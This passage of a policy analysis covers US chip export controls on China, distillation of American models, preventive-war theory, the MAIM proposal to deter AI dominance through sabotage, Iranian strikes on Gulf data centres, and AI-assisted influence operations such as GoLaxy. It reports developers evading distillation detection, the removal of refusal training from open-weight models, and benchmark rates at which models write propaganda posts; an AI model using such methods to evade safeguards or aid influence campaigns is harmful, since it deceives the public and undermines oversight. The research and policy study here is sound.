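The truce is the best evidence that economic escalation over technology can stop. Each government could do the other serious harm, and each had something specific to withdraw. But both also learned from the truce that each could shut down the other's factories, which is a good reason to spend the following year becoming less vulnerable. If they succeed, they will have less reason to hold back in the next dispute.

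### The 2026 rule on remote access

The United States began 2026 by loosening the controls. From 15 January, BIS reviewed applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters had to meet conditions that included certifying that American buyers had enough supply, having the chips tested in the United States and guarding against remote use by unauthorised customers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

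However, a Chinese developer could use Blackwell chips without importing them, by renting time on chips in Malaysia or Thailand and sending its data over the internet. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of using Blackwell-based servers in Thailand, probably to train its models, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). He said this broke American export rules. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment.

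An American rule targeting remote access to chips took effect on 19 November, while leaders were gathering for a summit in Shenzhen. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. Exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

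"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, compared with the tens of thousands of chips used to train frontier models. The rule adds up the processing performance of data centres that share work over a network, to stop operators from splitting a large cluster into small ones. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

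The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except when the buyer is headquartered in the United States. BIS cited the risk that chips would be diverted from these countries. They are not parties to the rivalry, but they now need the US government's permission for part of their digital infrastructure.

A Chinese company could still try to rent small amounts of computing power from many unconnected operators, or hide its ownership, since the rule depends on what the exporter knows. Scattered chips would be good enough for answering users' questions but much worse for training a large model, which needs thousands of processors to exchange data constantly. The rule is therefore likely to hurt training more than everyday use.

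### Measures against distillation

In distillation, developers use one model, the teacher, to answer a large set of questions, then train another model, the student, on the answers. The teacher is usually the stronger model. Distillation helps a laboratory that is short of chips because the heavy computation behind each answer runs only once, on American computers, and the laboratory can reuse the answer many times.

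Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), published by AsiaOne. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and built 10,750 bilingual training examples for an Alibaba model. They also warned that relying too heavily on this technique, called distillation, could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

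Distillation is not illegal in itself, and developers in many countries use it. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, but only through their terms of service. American officials warned Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026 that some distillation could amount to intellectual-property theft. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft, but made no firm commitment. In September the US government publicly accused Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. Kratsios had already accused Moonshot of this, saying it had distilled Anthropic's Fable model and switched between methods of access to avoid detection.

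The security argument is stronger than the commercial one. A separate Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that Chinese military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train defence systems. These documents make a chatbot's answers look like a military export to American officials, although they don't show whether any of the systems worked or entered service.

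The main defence so far has been technical safeguards that American companies built to detect and block the collection of model outputs. Stricter safeguards risk blocking legitimate customers, because someone who asks thousands of hard questions may be distilling a model or may simply be using the service they paid for.

### The bills before Congress

Three further measures were close to passing in December 2026. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported on 8 December that a senior House Republican had released the text of the annual defence bill, which included all three, and that the House could vote on it within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, explains what each measure would do.

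- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It also targets remote access and would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring of advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, including those from ASML and Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

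In Farrell and Newman's terms, denying access to chips is a chokepoint and monitoring their use is a panopticon. Nvidia has already moved towards monitoring by announcing that some cloud companies outside the United States must adopt software that can track its processors for government audits. Tracking has a clear use, since the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. But it also gives Beijing a security reason to distrust every American chip. China's internet regulator had already summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in the H20, which the company denied.

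The MATCH Act shows how much American power over the supply chain depends on other governments. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. Negotiators softened a ban on servicing restricted machines there to a requirement for American permission. The bill also exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China, including those of Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026).

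Support for the measures crosses party lines. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats pressing Trump over his dealings with Xi in September, while the main champion of the AI Overwatch Act, Jim Banks, is a Republican. Beijing denounced the three measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Writing the measures into law would make them harder to trade away. Trump was able to suspend the Affiliates Rule after one meeting with Xi, but a president can't suspend a statute that way unless Congress has allowed for it.

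### Whether the controls slow Chinese AI

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives the most specific evidence, citing unnamed people familiar with Chinese developers. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. The new chip rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) also lists DeepSeek among the affected companies, and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) estimates a possible lag of up to nine months.

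Moonshot's figure is a conditional forecast, and Z.AI's delay had more than one cause. Doubling the interval between releases also would not double the lag behind American models. Suppose a Chinese model is six months behind the frontier at release, and the frontier advances steadily. With a release every six months, the lag grows from six to twelve months before the next release and averages nine. With a release every twelve months, it grows from six to eighteen and averages twelve. On these invented numbers, the longer interval adds three months to the average lag, though it would add more if each new model also came out further behind.

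Chinese developers may also find ways to use less computing power. Z.AI released GLM-5.4 in late November, building on a model with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. This is the company's own claim, but DeepSeek had already shown that efficiency could make up for some of the missing chips.

People disagree about why Chinese models came so close to American ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. If Washington is right, blocking distillation should widen the gap quickly, and Chinese laboratories will struggle to overtake models they depend on. If the other two are right, the gap will widen less, and the skills that narrowed it will remain in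 China. GLM-5.5's delay slightly favours Washington's view, but one late model is weak evidence.

Overall, the controls probably slow Chinese frontier AI by months rather than years. Chinese companies have far less AI compute than their American rivals, and it would be surprising if this didn't hold them back. It is harder to establish how much of the shortage comes from the controls, since nobody can observe how many chips China would have bought without them.

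### Safety and time against self-reliance and hostility

The best argument for the controls is that a few extra months may matter a great deal if AI is about to become dangerous. But in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, a longer lead allows the leader to be more cautious without ensuring that it will be. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also race one another, and any of them could use the extra months to build the next model sooner. Controls would improve safety most reliably if they required American companies to use the time for safety work, but neither the November rule nor the three bills, as their supporters describe them, includes such a requirement.

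Critics argue that the controls push China to build its own supply chain, and that the United States would then lose both the sales and the leverage. Farrell and Newman warned that overusing a hub carries this risk. The criticism is only partly right, because Beijing was already spending heavily on self-reliance in chips well before 2022. The outcome critics fear is also still distant, since Huawei produces far less AI compute than Nvidia. But the controls did give Chinese companies that used to prefer Nvidia a reason to support the government's plan, because a worse domestic chip that is always available can look like the safer purchase.

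The two sides of this argument disagree partly because they are considering different periods. Over the next two or three years, China cannot replace what it loses, so the controls are effective. Over ten or fifteen years it might, and the United States would then face a rival that has its own factories and still resents the embargo. Someone who expects the most dangerous AI to arrive soon should therefore view the controls more favorably than someone who expects it in the 2040s.

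Chip export controls and countermeasures do increase hostility, but the hostility observed so far has been economic, consisting of licences, tariffs, bans and accusations. The worst exchange, in October 2025, lasted about three weeks. Controls would contribute to a war only if something else also went wrong. For example, China might cut off the magnets that American weapons need, and during a crisis over Taiwan the Pentagon might treat this as preparation for an attack.

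Controls could also weaken one restraint on such a crisis. The less China can buy from TSMC, the less it loses if a war destroys the factories. This effect is probably still small. The controls cover only advanced chips, and China depends on imports of many other kinds, so it still has a strong economic reason to keep the factories running. Tighter controls and greater Chinese self-reliance would both weaken that reason.

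## Why a state that is falling behind might attack or sabotage its rival

In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that falls behind can only cut its own precautions or accept defeat. A real state can also try to stop the leader, for example with a preventive attack, which a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. The attack may be open war, or sabotage that the victim never traces to the attacker. The United States uses export controls to lengthen its lead over China, so it matters under what conditions a government would rather fight than fall further behind.

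### The commitment problem

War is costly for both sides, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. He answers that governments hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve, so each may misjudge what the other would accept. He also describes a commitment problem, in which both governments see a deal that is better than war, but one would have a reason to break it later and no higher authority can enforce it.

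Suppose a rising state and a declining state are dividing a prize, such as influence over a region, that is worth 1 in each of six periods. In each period the rising state makes an offer, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. War causes each side a one-time loss of 0.2, and the winner takes the whole prize in every remaining period. The declining state has a 0.6 probability of winning a war in the first period and a lower probability from the second period on.

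If the declining state fights at once, it can expect 6 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 3.4. If it accepts peace, it can get at most the whole prize, worth 1, in the first period. After that, the rising state will offer only as much as the declining state could get by fighting, because it has no reason to offer more.

| | Chance of winning falls to 0.2 | Chance of winning falls to 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Peace, first period | 1 | 1 |
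| Peace, other five periods | 5 × 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 5 × 0.55 − 0.2 = 2.55 |
| Best credible peace | 1.8 | 3.55 |
| Fighting now | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Result | War | Peace |

The break-even point is 0.52, so a fall of more than eight percentage points makes war the better choice.

Both states would still do better with a deal than with that war. If the rising state gave up 0.6 in every period, the declining state would get 3.6 in total, and the rising state would keep 2.4 instead of the 2.2 it could expect from fighting. But from the second period on, the rising state could get away with giving a total of 0.8 instead of the 3.0 it had promised, and both governments know this in advance.

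Slightly increasing the losses from war doesn't make peace the better choice, because larger losses also weaken the declining state's threat to fight later, so it will get smaller offers. Peace would become the better choice only if the losses exceeded 2.6, more than two-fifths of the whole prize.

Fearon points out that the declining state in such a case may attack even if it does not expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. This can happen even when both sides read each other's motives correctly, whereas the security dilemma usually depends on a misreading. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in the other commitment problems Fearon describes, including pre-emptive attacks.

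Germany in 1914 is Fearon's main example. German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would let it press harder in the Balkans, where Germany's ally Austria-Hungary was vulnerable. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody would have believed the promise would last. Fearon doesn't think this fear caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but it made them much more willing to risk war.

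His remedy is for the rising state to give away or limit some of its new strength. In older European diplomacy, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make compensating gains. The nearest equivalent today would be sharing AI capabilities or chips with a rival, which is the opposite of what export controls do.

### Belief in a decisive advantage

Some writers expect advanced AI to shift power much more than Russia's army did. They describe a decisive strategic advantage that would let one state get its way in every area of power indefinitely. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, but warn that a rival might take extreme action merely because it believed it was.

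In the example, even a weak belief that AI will shift the balance of power might lead the declining state to attack. Suppose its leaders are unsure whether AI will cut their chance of winning to 0.2 or leave it at 0.6. Peace is worth 1.8 to them in the first case and 3.8 in the second, while fighting now is worth 3.4. They should attack if they think the first case has a probability above one in five. With that belief, they would start a war even if AI was never going to change the balance of power.

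American politicians have given rivals reasons for such a belief. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's call for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Even if Chinese officials doubted every prediction about AGI, they could still worry about what an American government that believed those predictions might do.

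Thirty years after his original paper, Fearon argued in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AI is unlikely to give a state the feared advantage. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. AI would change this only if it enabled either a strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them. Such a strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test together beforehand, and the rival could respond with decoys and better hiding places.

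Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, won by the side willing to run the greater risk. Applied to the example, this means that a nuclear-armed state that falls behind in AI would lose less bargaining power than a drop to 0.2 implies, and the cost of war could be far above 2.6. Both changes make peace more likely. The argument applies better to threats to a nuclear state's survival than to disputes over territory, and Fearon accepts that AI could help an attacker in the early stages of a war over Taiwan.

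In the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe than on whether they are right. But he also says China might not want to attack, because it could let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, copy the results and put them to use faster. Sabotage would then damage work that China hoped to benefit from. The evidence of distillation by Chinese developers fits this strategy fairly well.

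Rendall and colleagues are also doubtful that a state would start a preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly.

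The leading state might also be tempted to attack. If it has only a temporary monopoly on AGI, it has a reason to act before that advantage disappears. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), ask whether states might go to war to secure the benefits of AGI for themselves as well as to deny them to others.

A leading state could try to reassure its rivals, and Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do so. A public promise would be weak, because a government with overwhelming power might gain far more by breaking its word than it would lose in reputation. The leaders who made the promise might also leave office, or want different things once they were dominant. Patell and Guest suggest measures such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave. They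 don't expect this to satisfy a rival that is certain the United States will dominate it, but a rival that is unsure needs much less persuading. In the example, reducing its suspicion from 30% to 15% would be enough to prevent the war.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded Scale AI. They start from the claim that a great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. If every state expected this, none would gain by trying to dominate. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear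 attack without being destroyed in return.

Under MAIM, governments would watch each other's most advanced AI projects. If one government seemed to be seeking dominance, its rivals could respond with covert sabotage, then with open cyberattacks, and only as a last resort with physical strikes. To keep such a response from growing into a war, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to tell each other in advance what would provoke each step, build data centres far from cities and let outsiders see some of what happens inside them.

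MAIM is attractive because it might work without trust. Hendrycks and Khoja, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), defend it by arguing that states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them, which is the commitment problem again. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), point out that mutual deterrence would also slow both sides down instead of speeding them up as a race does.

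States have sabotaged dangerous technology before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyber operations against the nuclear programmes of North Korea and, with Israel's help, Iran. But none of these is an example of successful deterrence, because in each case the programme went ahead and the saboteurs acted. Of the three targets, only North Korea had nuclear weapons.

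Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails. A nuclear attack crosses a clear red line, and the attacker can be confident of a devastating reply. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* similarly finds that the proposal does not meet the standard conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat. An attempt to build superintelligence might have no obvious starting point. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about AI taking over the work of improving AI, but companies already use AI for a growing share of that work, so governments would have to agree on how much is too much.

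Telling rivals in advance what would provoke a response, as the MAIM paper proposes, would reduce the confusion. But Mueller notes that a precise red line also shows an opponent how close it can safely come. Governments also dislike binding themselves, and in the past decade both American and Russian leaders have failed to carry out threats of this kind.

Monitoring a rival is an even harder problem. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* holds that a stable arrangement would require each side to see what the other is doing and to be able to sabotage it. The MAIM proposal would rely on spies and on more openness about data centres. Spies could probably learn that a laboratory had a stronger model than it had released, but it would be much harder to learn whether that model was about to give anyone a decisive advantage. A state that misjudged this would either let its rival gain that advantage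 or attack an ordinary commercial project. The better security that companies need against criminals would also make it harder for a rival government to check that they are not doing anything alarming.

Even a government with good information might not be able to stop a project, because a developer can spread its computing over many sites and keep copies of its models elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. One answer, by MAIM's logic, is that an attacker doesn't need to destroy the programme. If the leader is only a few months ahead, a delay of a few months removes most of the reason for its bid. The leader would also slow its own training by dispersing its chips. This answer is fairly good for now, but it would weaken if developers learned to train efficiently across distant sites.

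The most serious objection is that the victim might retaliate and start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that physical attacks are a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this reply may fail if AI projects become resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack, because missiles would then be the only remaining threat. Mueller explains why the victim could find it hard to choose a response. A state that is losing the race might accept damage to its own AI sector in exchange for damage to the leader's. Because most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, a like-for-like exchange with China would hurt the United States more. Washington would therefore have to threaten something worse to deter sabotage, and Beijing might not believe the threat. If the sabotage was covert, Washington might not know whom to blame.

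Delaney later broke the case for MAIM into separate claims in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written for the think tank IAPS. The first claim is about what China will expect from an American superintelligence, so the proposal starts from what Chinese leaders believe rather than from a fact about AI. Those leaders have little reason to threaten an attack unless they expect to be dominated, and if they do expect it, they may attack whether or not anyone has agreed on rules.

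MAIM is therefore more convincing as a warning about what frightened states might do than as a plan for keeping them at peace. Some of its critics propose ways to make states less afraid. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare for whatever AI-enabled weapons its rivals develop, without trying to win the race or slow it. Resilience makes a small attack less tempting, but it would also weaken MAIM, which needs every AI project to remain vulnerable.

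### The Iranian strikes on Gulf data centres

In early March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iran sent swarms of drones against American-owned data centres in the Gulf, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). The drones damaged facilities in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. More than six months later, both sites were still mostly offline. AWS had told customers to move their data to other regions and had given no date for finishing the repairs.

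In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain in another attack, using cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). This was a claim by one side in a war, but AWS has also confirmed serious damage. In September, it said the Iranian strikes had permanently destroyed some customers' data in both Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

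The backup system failed because it was designed for smaller accidents. AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres kept apart so that a fire or power cut in one does not affect the others. According to CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*, this protection was not enough when the strikes damaged several facilities in the same region. A copy in another country would have survived, but some customers may not have wanted to pay for one, or may have faced rules about keeping data in their own country.

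Iran was responding to a war that had already begun, and AI does not appear to have been its reason for attacking. In *Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (2026), the state broadcaster Press TV described the strikes as retaliation for American and Israeli aggression. Nothing in these reports suggests that Iran was trying to stop the United States from reaching superintelligence, or that it feared it would later decline because of AI. The strikes are therefore not an example of the preventive attack that Fearon's theory describes, and they do not show that MAIM works. They fit Mueller's 2025 warning that AI facilities might come under attack in wars with other causes, such as a war over Taiwan.

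Iran put large commercial data centres out of action for months, which supports the MAIM argument that such sites are hard to protect. But the sites were close to Iran, in small countries that depend on others for much of their defence. A strike on data centres in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be a very different undertaking, and it would invite retaliation from a nuclear power.

The damage also affected plans for AI in the region. The Emirates had spent years persuading Washington to sell them advanced chips, and in May 2025 they announced a 5-gigawatt data centre complex with OpenAI as its first tenant. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI had not signed a lease by September 2026, although the delay may have had other causes. The Emirates are now considering putting data centres underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. That would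 protect them better in another war with Iran. If the United States or China moved its most advanced AI projects underground, a worried rival would have fewer ways to interfere short of a major attack, and more reason to act before construction was finished.

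## How AI is used to run an influence campaign

An influence operation goes through much the same stages as an advertising campaign. The operator studies an audience, sets up accounts, writes the content, spreads it and reports the results to the client. Unlike in advertising, the accounts are fake and the client stays hidden. AI helps at every stage, but far more with writing posts than with getting real people to read them.

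The most detailed evidence about one such business, the Beijing data company GoLaxy, comes from a leak. In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former government technologist at Vanderbilt University, a link to a batch of the company's internal documents in Chinese, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. A disgruntled employee seems to have leaked them, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). Goldstein and Benson have since put the 399-page archive online in *The GoLaxy Documents*. Some of the pages pitch a product called GoPro, or Smart Propaganda System, which GoLaxy presents as covering a whole campaign from monitoring to posting. Because these are sales pitches, they may describe more than GoLaxy has done.

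### How Chinese agencies buy these services

GoLaxy's industry exists mainly to monitor people inside China. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) traces the industry to the Communist Party's belief that public criticism threatens its rule. In 2016 a central directive made government bodies at every level responsible for responding promptly when criticism spreads online. Courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices began to buy services that track what people post about these institutions and alert them before a complaint spreads widely. Procurement records show that agencies buy from many competing vendors, often local ones.

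Many of these vendors are offshoots of state media. Others, including GoLaxy, came out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a huge state research organisation. According to *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026), the leadership usually sets the aims, the academy develops the people and the technology, and its spin-off companies sell the resulting products to state agencies.

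Vendors also sell ways to intervene. Inside China, an agency can censor a discussion or send in commenters to steer it. Agencies mostly can't censor discussions abroad, so they rely on commenters there. Ohlberg found that even small Chinese cities with little international exposure now want their vendors to cover Western platforms and control thousands of fake accounts there, partly because Chinese citizens and emigrants use those platforms.

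Military and intelligence agencies are customers too, though they seldom publish what they buy. The clients listed in GoLaxy's leaked documents include China's internet regulator, the government office for Taiwan affairs and an army unit that runs psychological operations against Taiwan. This account comes from The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab. GoLaxy told The New York Times that it has no government affiliation, but former American officials told the newspaper that US intelligence had confirmed the company's work for Chinese intelligence and security agencies.

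Because so many agencies buy from the same market, a foreign government that finds a cluster of fake Chinese accounts may not know whether the client is, for example, the army or a provincial city worried about its reputation. Similar services exist outside China. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, from November 2026, traces accounts that promoted Nvidia and attacked chip export controls to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have gone out of business.

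### Studying the audience

Goldstein told The Record that a decade ago he would sort people into groups using 10 or 20 variables, such as region, race and income, and that this was good enough. GoLaxy's documents, by contrast, describe profiles of individuals. The New York Times reports that the company collects 1.8 million articles a day from the Chinese platform WeChat, millions of posts from X and a much smaller number from Facebook.

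GoLaxy pays the closest attention to Taiwan. Its database holds profiles of 170 politicians and about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every person on the island. It also links parties to their leaders and their attitudes to China, so a user could, for example, find the politicians who lead anti-China campaigns in a particular place. For Hong Kong, GoLaxy says it filtered 180,000 Twitter users down to about 3,000 key people and just over 100 opinion leaders.

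The files on Americans alarmed Goldstein most, but they show less than the files on Taiwan. GoLaxy claims to have profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress, according to The New York Times, and all those named in the documents are Republicans. The Online Citizen describes a template covering every member of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023, so one of the two outlets may have misread the number. GoLaxy also tracks more than 2,000 other American political and public figures and 4,000 right-wing influencers and Trump supporters. Nobody outside the company knows how detailed these files are or what it does with them. GoLaxy says its data comes mainly from open sources, and a list of politicians' public positions would not be unusual for a lobbying firm.

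Even a very good profile only shows the operator whom to approach and what those people already think, so the operator still needs someone to approach them.

### Building personas

During the 2019 Hong Kong protests, Chinese state-backed accounts were easy to spot because they reused stock photographs and repeated identical lines. Generative AI can give each fake person a separate biography, face and way of writing, and can keep up a conversation in character. GoLaxy has data on 23 million people, but one project in the company's documents aimed for a relatively small set of at least 100 such personas, able to interact in Mandarin, Taiwanese and English across ten scripted scenarios.

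Fake accounts are scarcer than characters to run them. Ohlberg explains that Western platforms have become good at detecting coordinated accounts, so GoLaxy moved from bulk automation towards imitating ordinary users, which takes more work per account. The documents suggest that it struggled to create fake people on Facebook and was short of money. Doublethink Lab could confidently tie only four accounts to the company.

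An account's earlier posts can also reveal that it is part of an influence operation. One person in India hired an operation to comment on her behalf, then found that the same accounts had previously posted for the party she opposed. She was one of 72 people in Taiwan and India interviewed around the 2024 elections for *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025).

### Producing content

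Troll farms used to employ dozens or hundreds of people to write posts, sometimes in poor English, and they often copied the same text across many accounts to save effort. AI makes it easy to write each post differently, which helps the posts get past both software and human fact-checkers. An Indian influencer told Daepp and colleagues that ChatGPT wrote more varied captions than a hired writer would.

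Daepp and colleagues found that the other big gains were in language and format. A political consultant from northern India could now work anywhere in the country, because local staff used ChatGPT to translate for him. In Taiwan, fact-checkers had long identified mainland Chinese operators by their mistakes in converting simplified characters to the traditional ones used there, but AI removes many of those mistakes. AI also let producers of low-quality articles move into video, which is harder to search and check.

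Convincing fakes of politicians were much rarer than the interviewees had expected. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, for example by drawing a candidate as a cartoon, because a realistic fake could lead to a defamation case or drive away future clients. Such cartoons could still be persuasive. In Taiwan, the main worry was that large numbers of posts, true or false, would crowd out other discussion.

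These findings come from elections in 2024, when video generators were much worse than they are now. The interviewees in Taiwan fight propaganda, so they can describe only what they have caught. Better technology would not remove the legal and social reasons for restraint in India, but those reasons don't apply to an anonymous operator abroad, who has no local reputation to lose and little fear of arrest.

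### How far AI models comply

AI companies can train their models to refuse to help with influence campaigns. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) measures how often the models refuse. Its system collects about a million items a week from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran, extracts claims that would do harm if people believed them, and drops those that pass a fact-check. It then prompts 17 models to write social media posts supporting a sample of the remaining claims, using four kinds of request. None of the requests mentions propaganda or where the claim came from. A model counts as complying if its post keeps the claim intact or makes it worse.

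Compliance ranged from 9% to 91%, and larger models were not consistently safer. Two control tests, one with harmless political facts and one with well-founded criticism of China, help explain the differences.

| Model | State-backed claims | Harmless facts | Criticism of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 9% | 70% | 55% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44% | 95% | 77% |
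| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| Ministral 14B (Mistral) | 91% | 96% | 98% |

Claude Haiku's low score is partly due to its caution about political posts in general. Kimi K3's low score may be partly due to censorship, because Moonshot's filter blocked more than a quarter of the requests that criticised China. At the other extreme, Mistral's three models invented extra details in more than 60% of their responses, which made the original claims more harmful.

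Quelle and colleagues tested only English requests and used another AI model as the judge, though it agreed with human reviewers 92% of the time on whether a model had complied. A bigger problem for using refusals to stop propaganda is that an operator needs only one model that complies. With an open-weight model, the operator can also remove the training that makes it refuse and run it privately. Refusals by companies such as Anthropic therefore lead operators to switch tools more often than to stop. That is still useful, because a company can monitor its own service and ban users, as OpenAI did with the accounts described in its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*.

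### Distributing it

China's paid commenters are known as the 50-Cent Party, after the fee they supposedly get for each post. Many others are government employees, and the Communist Youth League has organised about 20 million part-time volunteers. Ohlberg describes apps for managing them. One, called Army Dog, lets an administrator hand out tasks and talking points and check who has posted what.

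GoPro's designers wanted to replace much of this work with a dashboard from which one operator could run hundreds of fake accounts on Twitter, Facebook and Telegram. Ohlberg concludes that fully automatic systems are still mostly at the testing stage and that people do much of the work with help from software. Cost may be one reason. In India, where labour is cheap, operators kept paying people to post and used AI only to vary the wording.

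The posts in an influence campaign may have little effect. During the pandemic, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's policies, hoping to build support for "Zero Covid". The campaign seems to have made little difference, and public opposition eventually forced the government to change the policy. However, a crude network can do damage without persuading anyone. Ohlberg points out that it can flood a discussion at a sensitive moment, or report a critic's posts in bulk so that the platform removes them.

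### Reporting to the client, and what GoLaxy deployed

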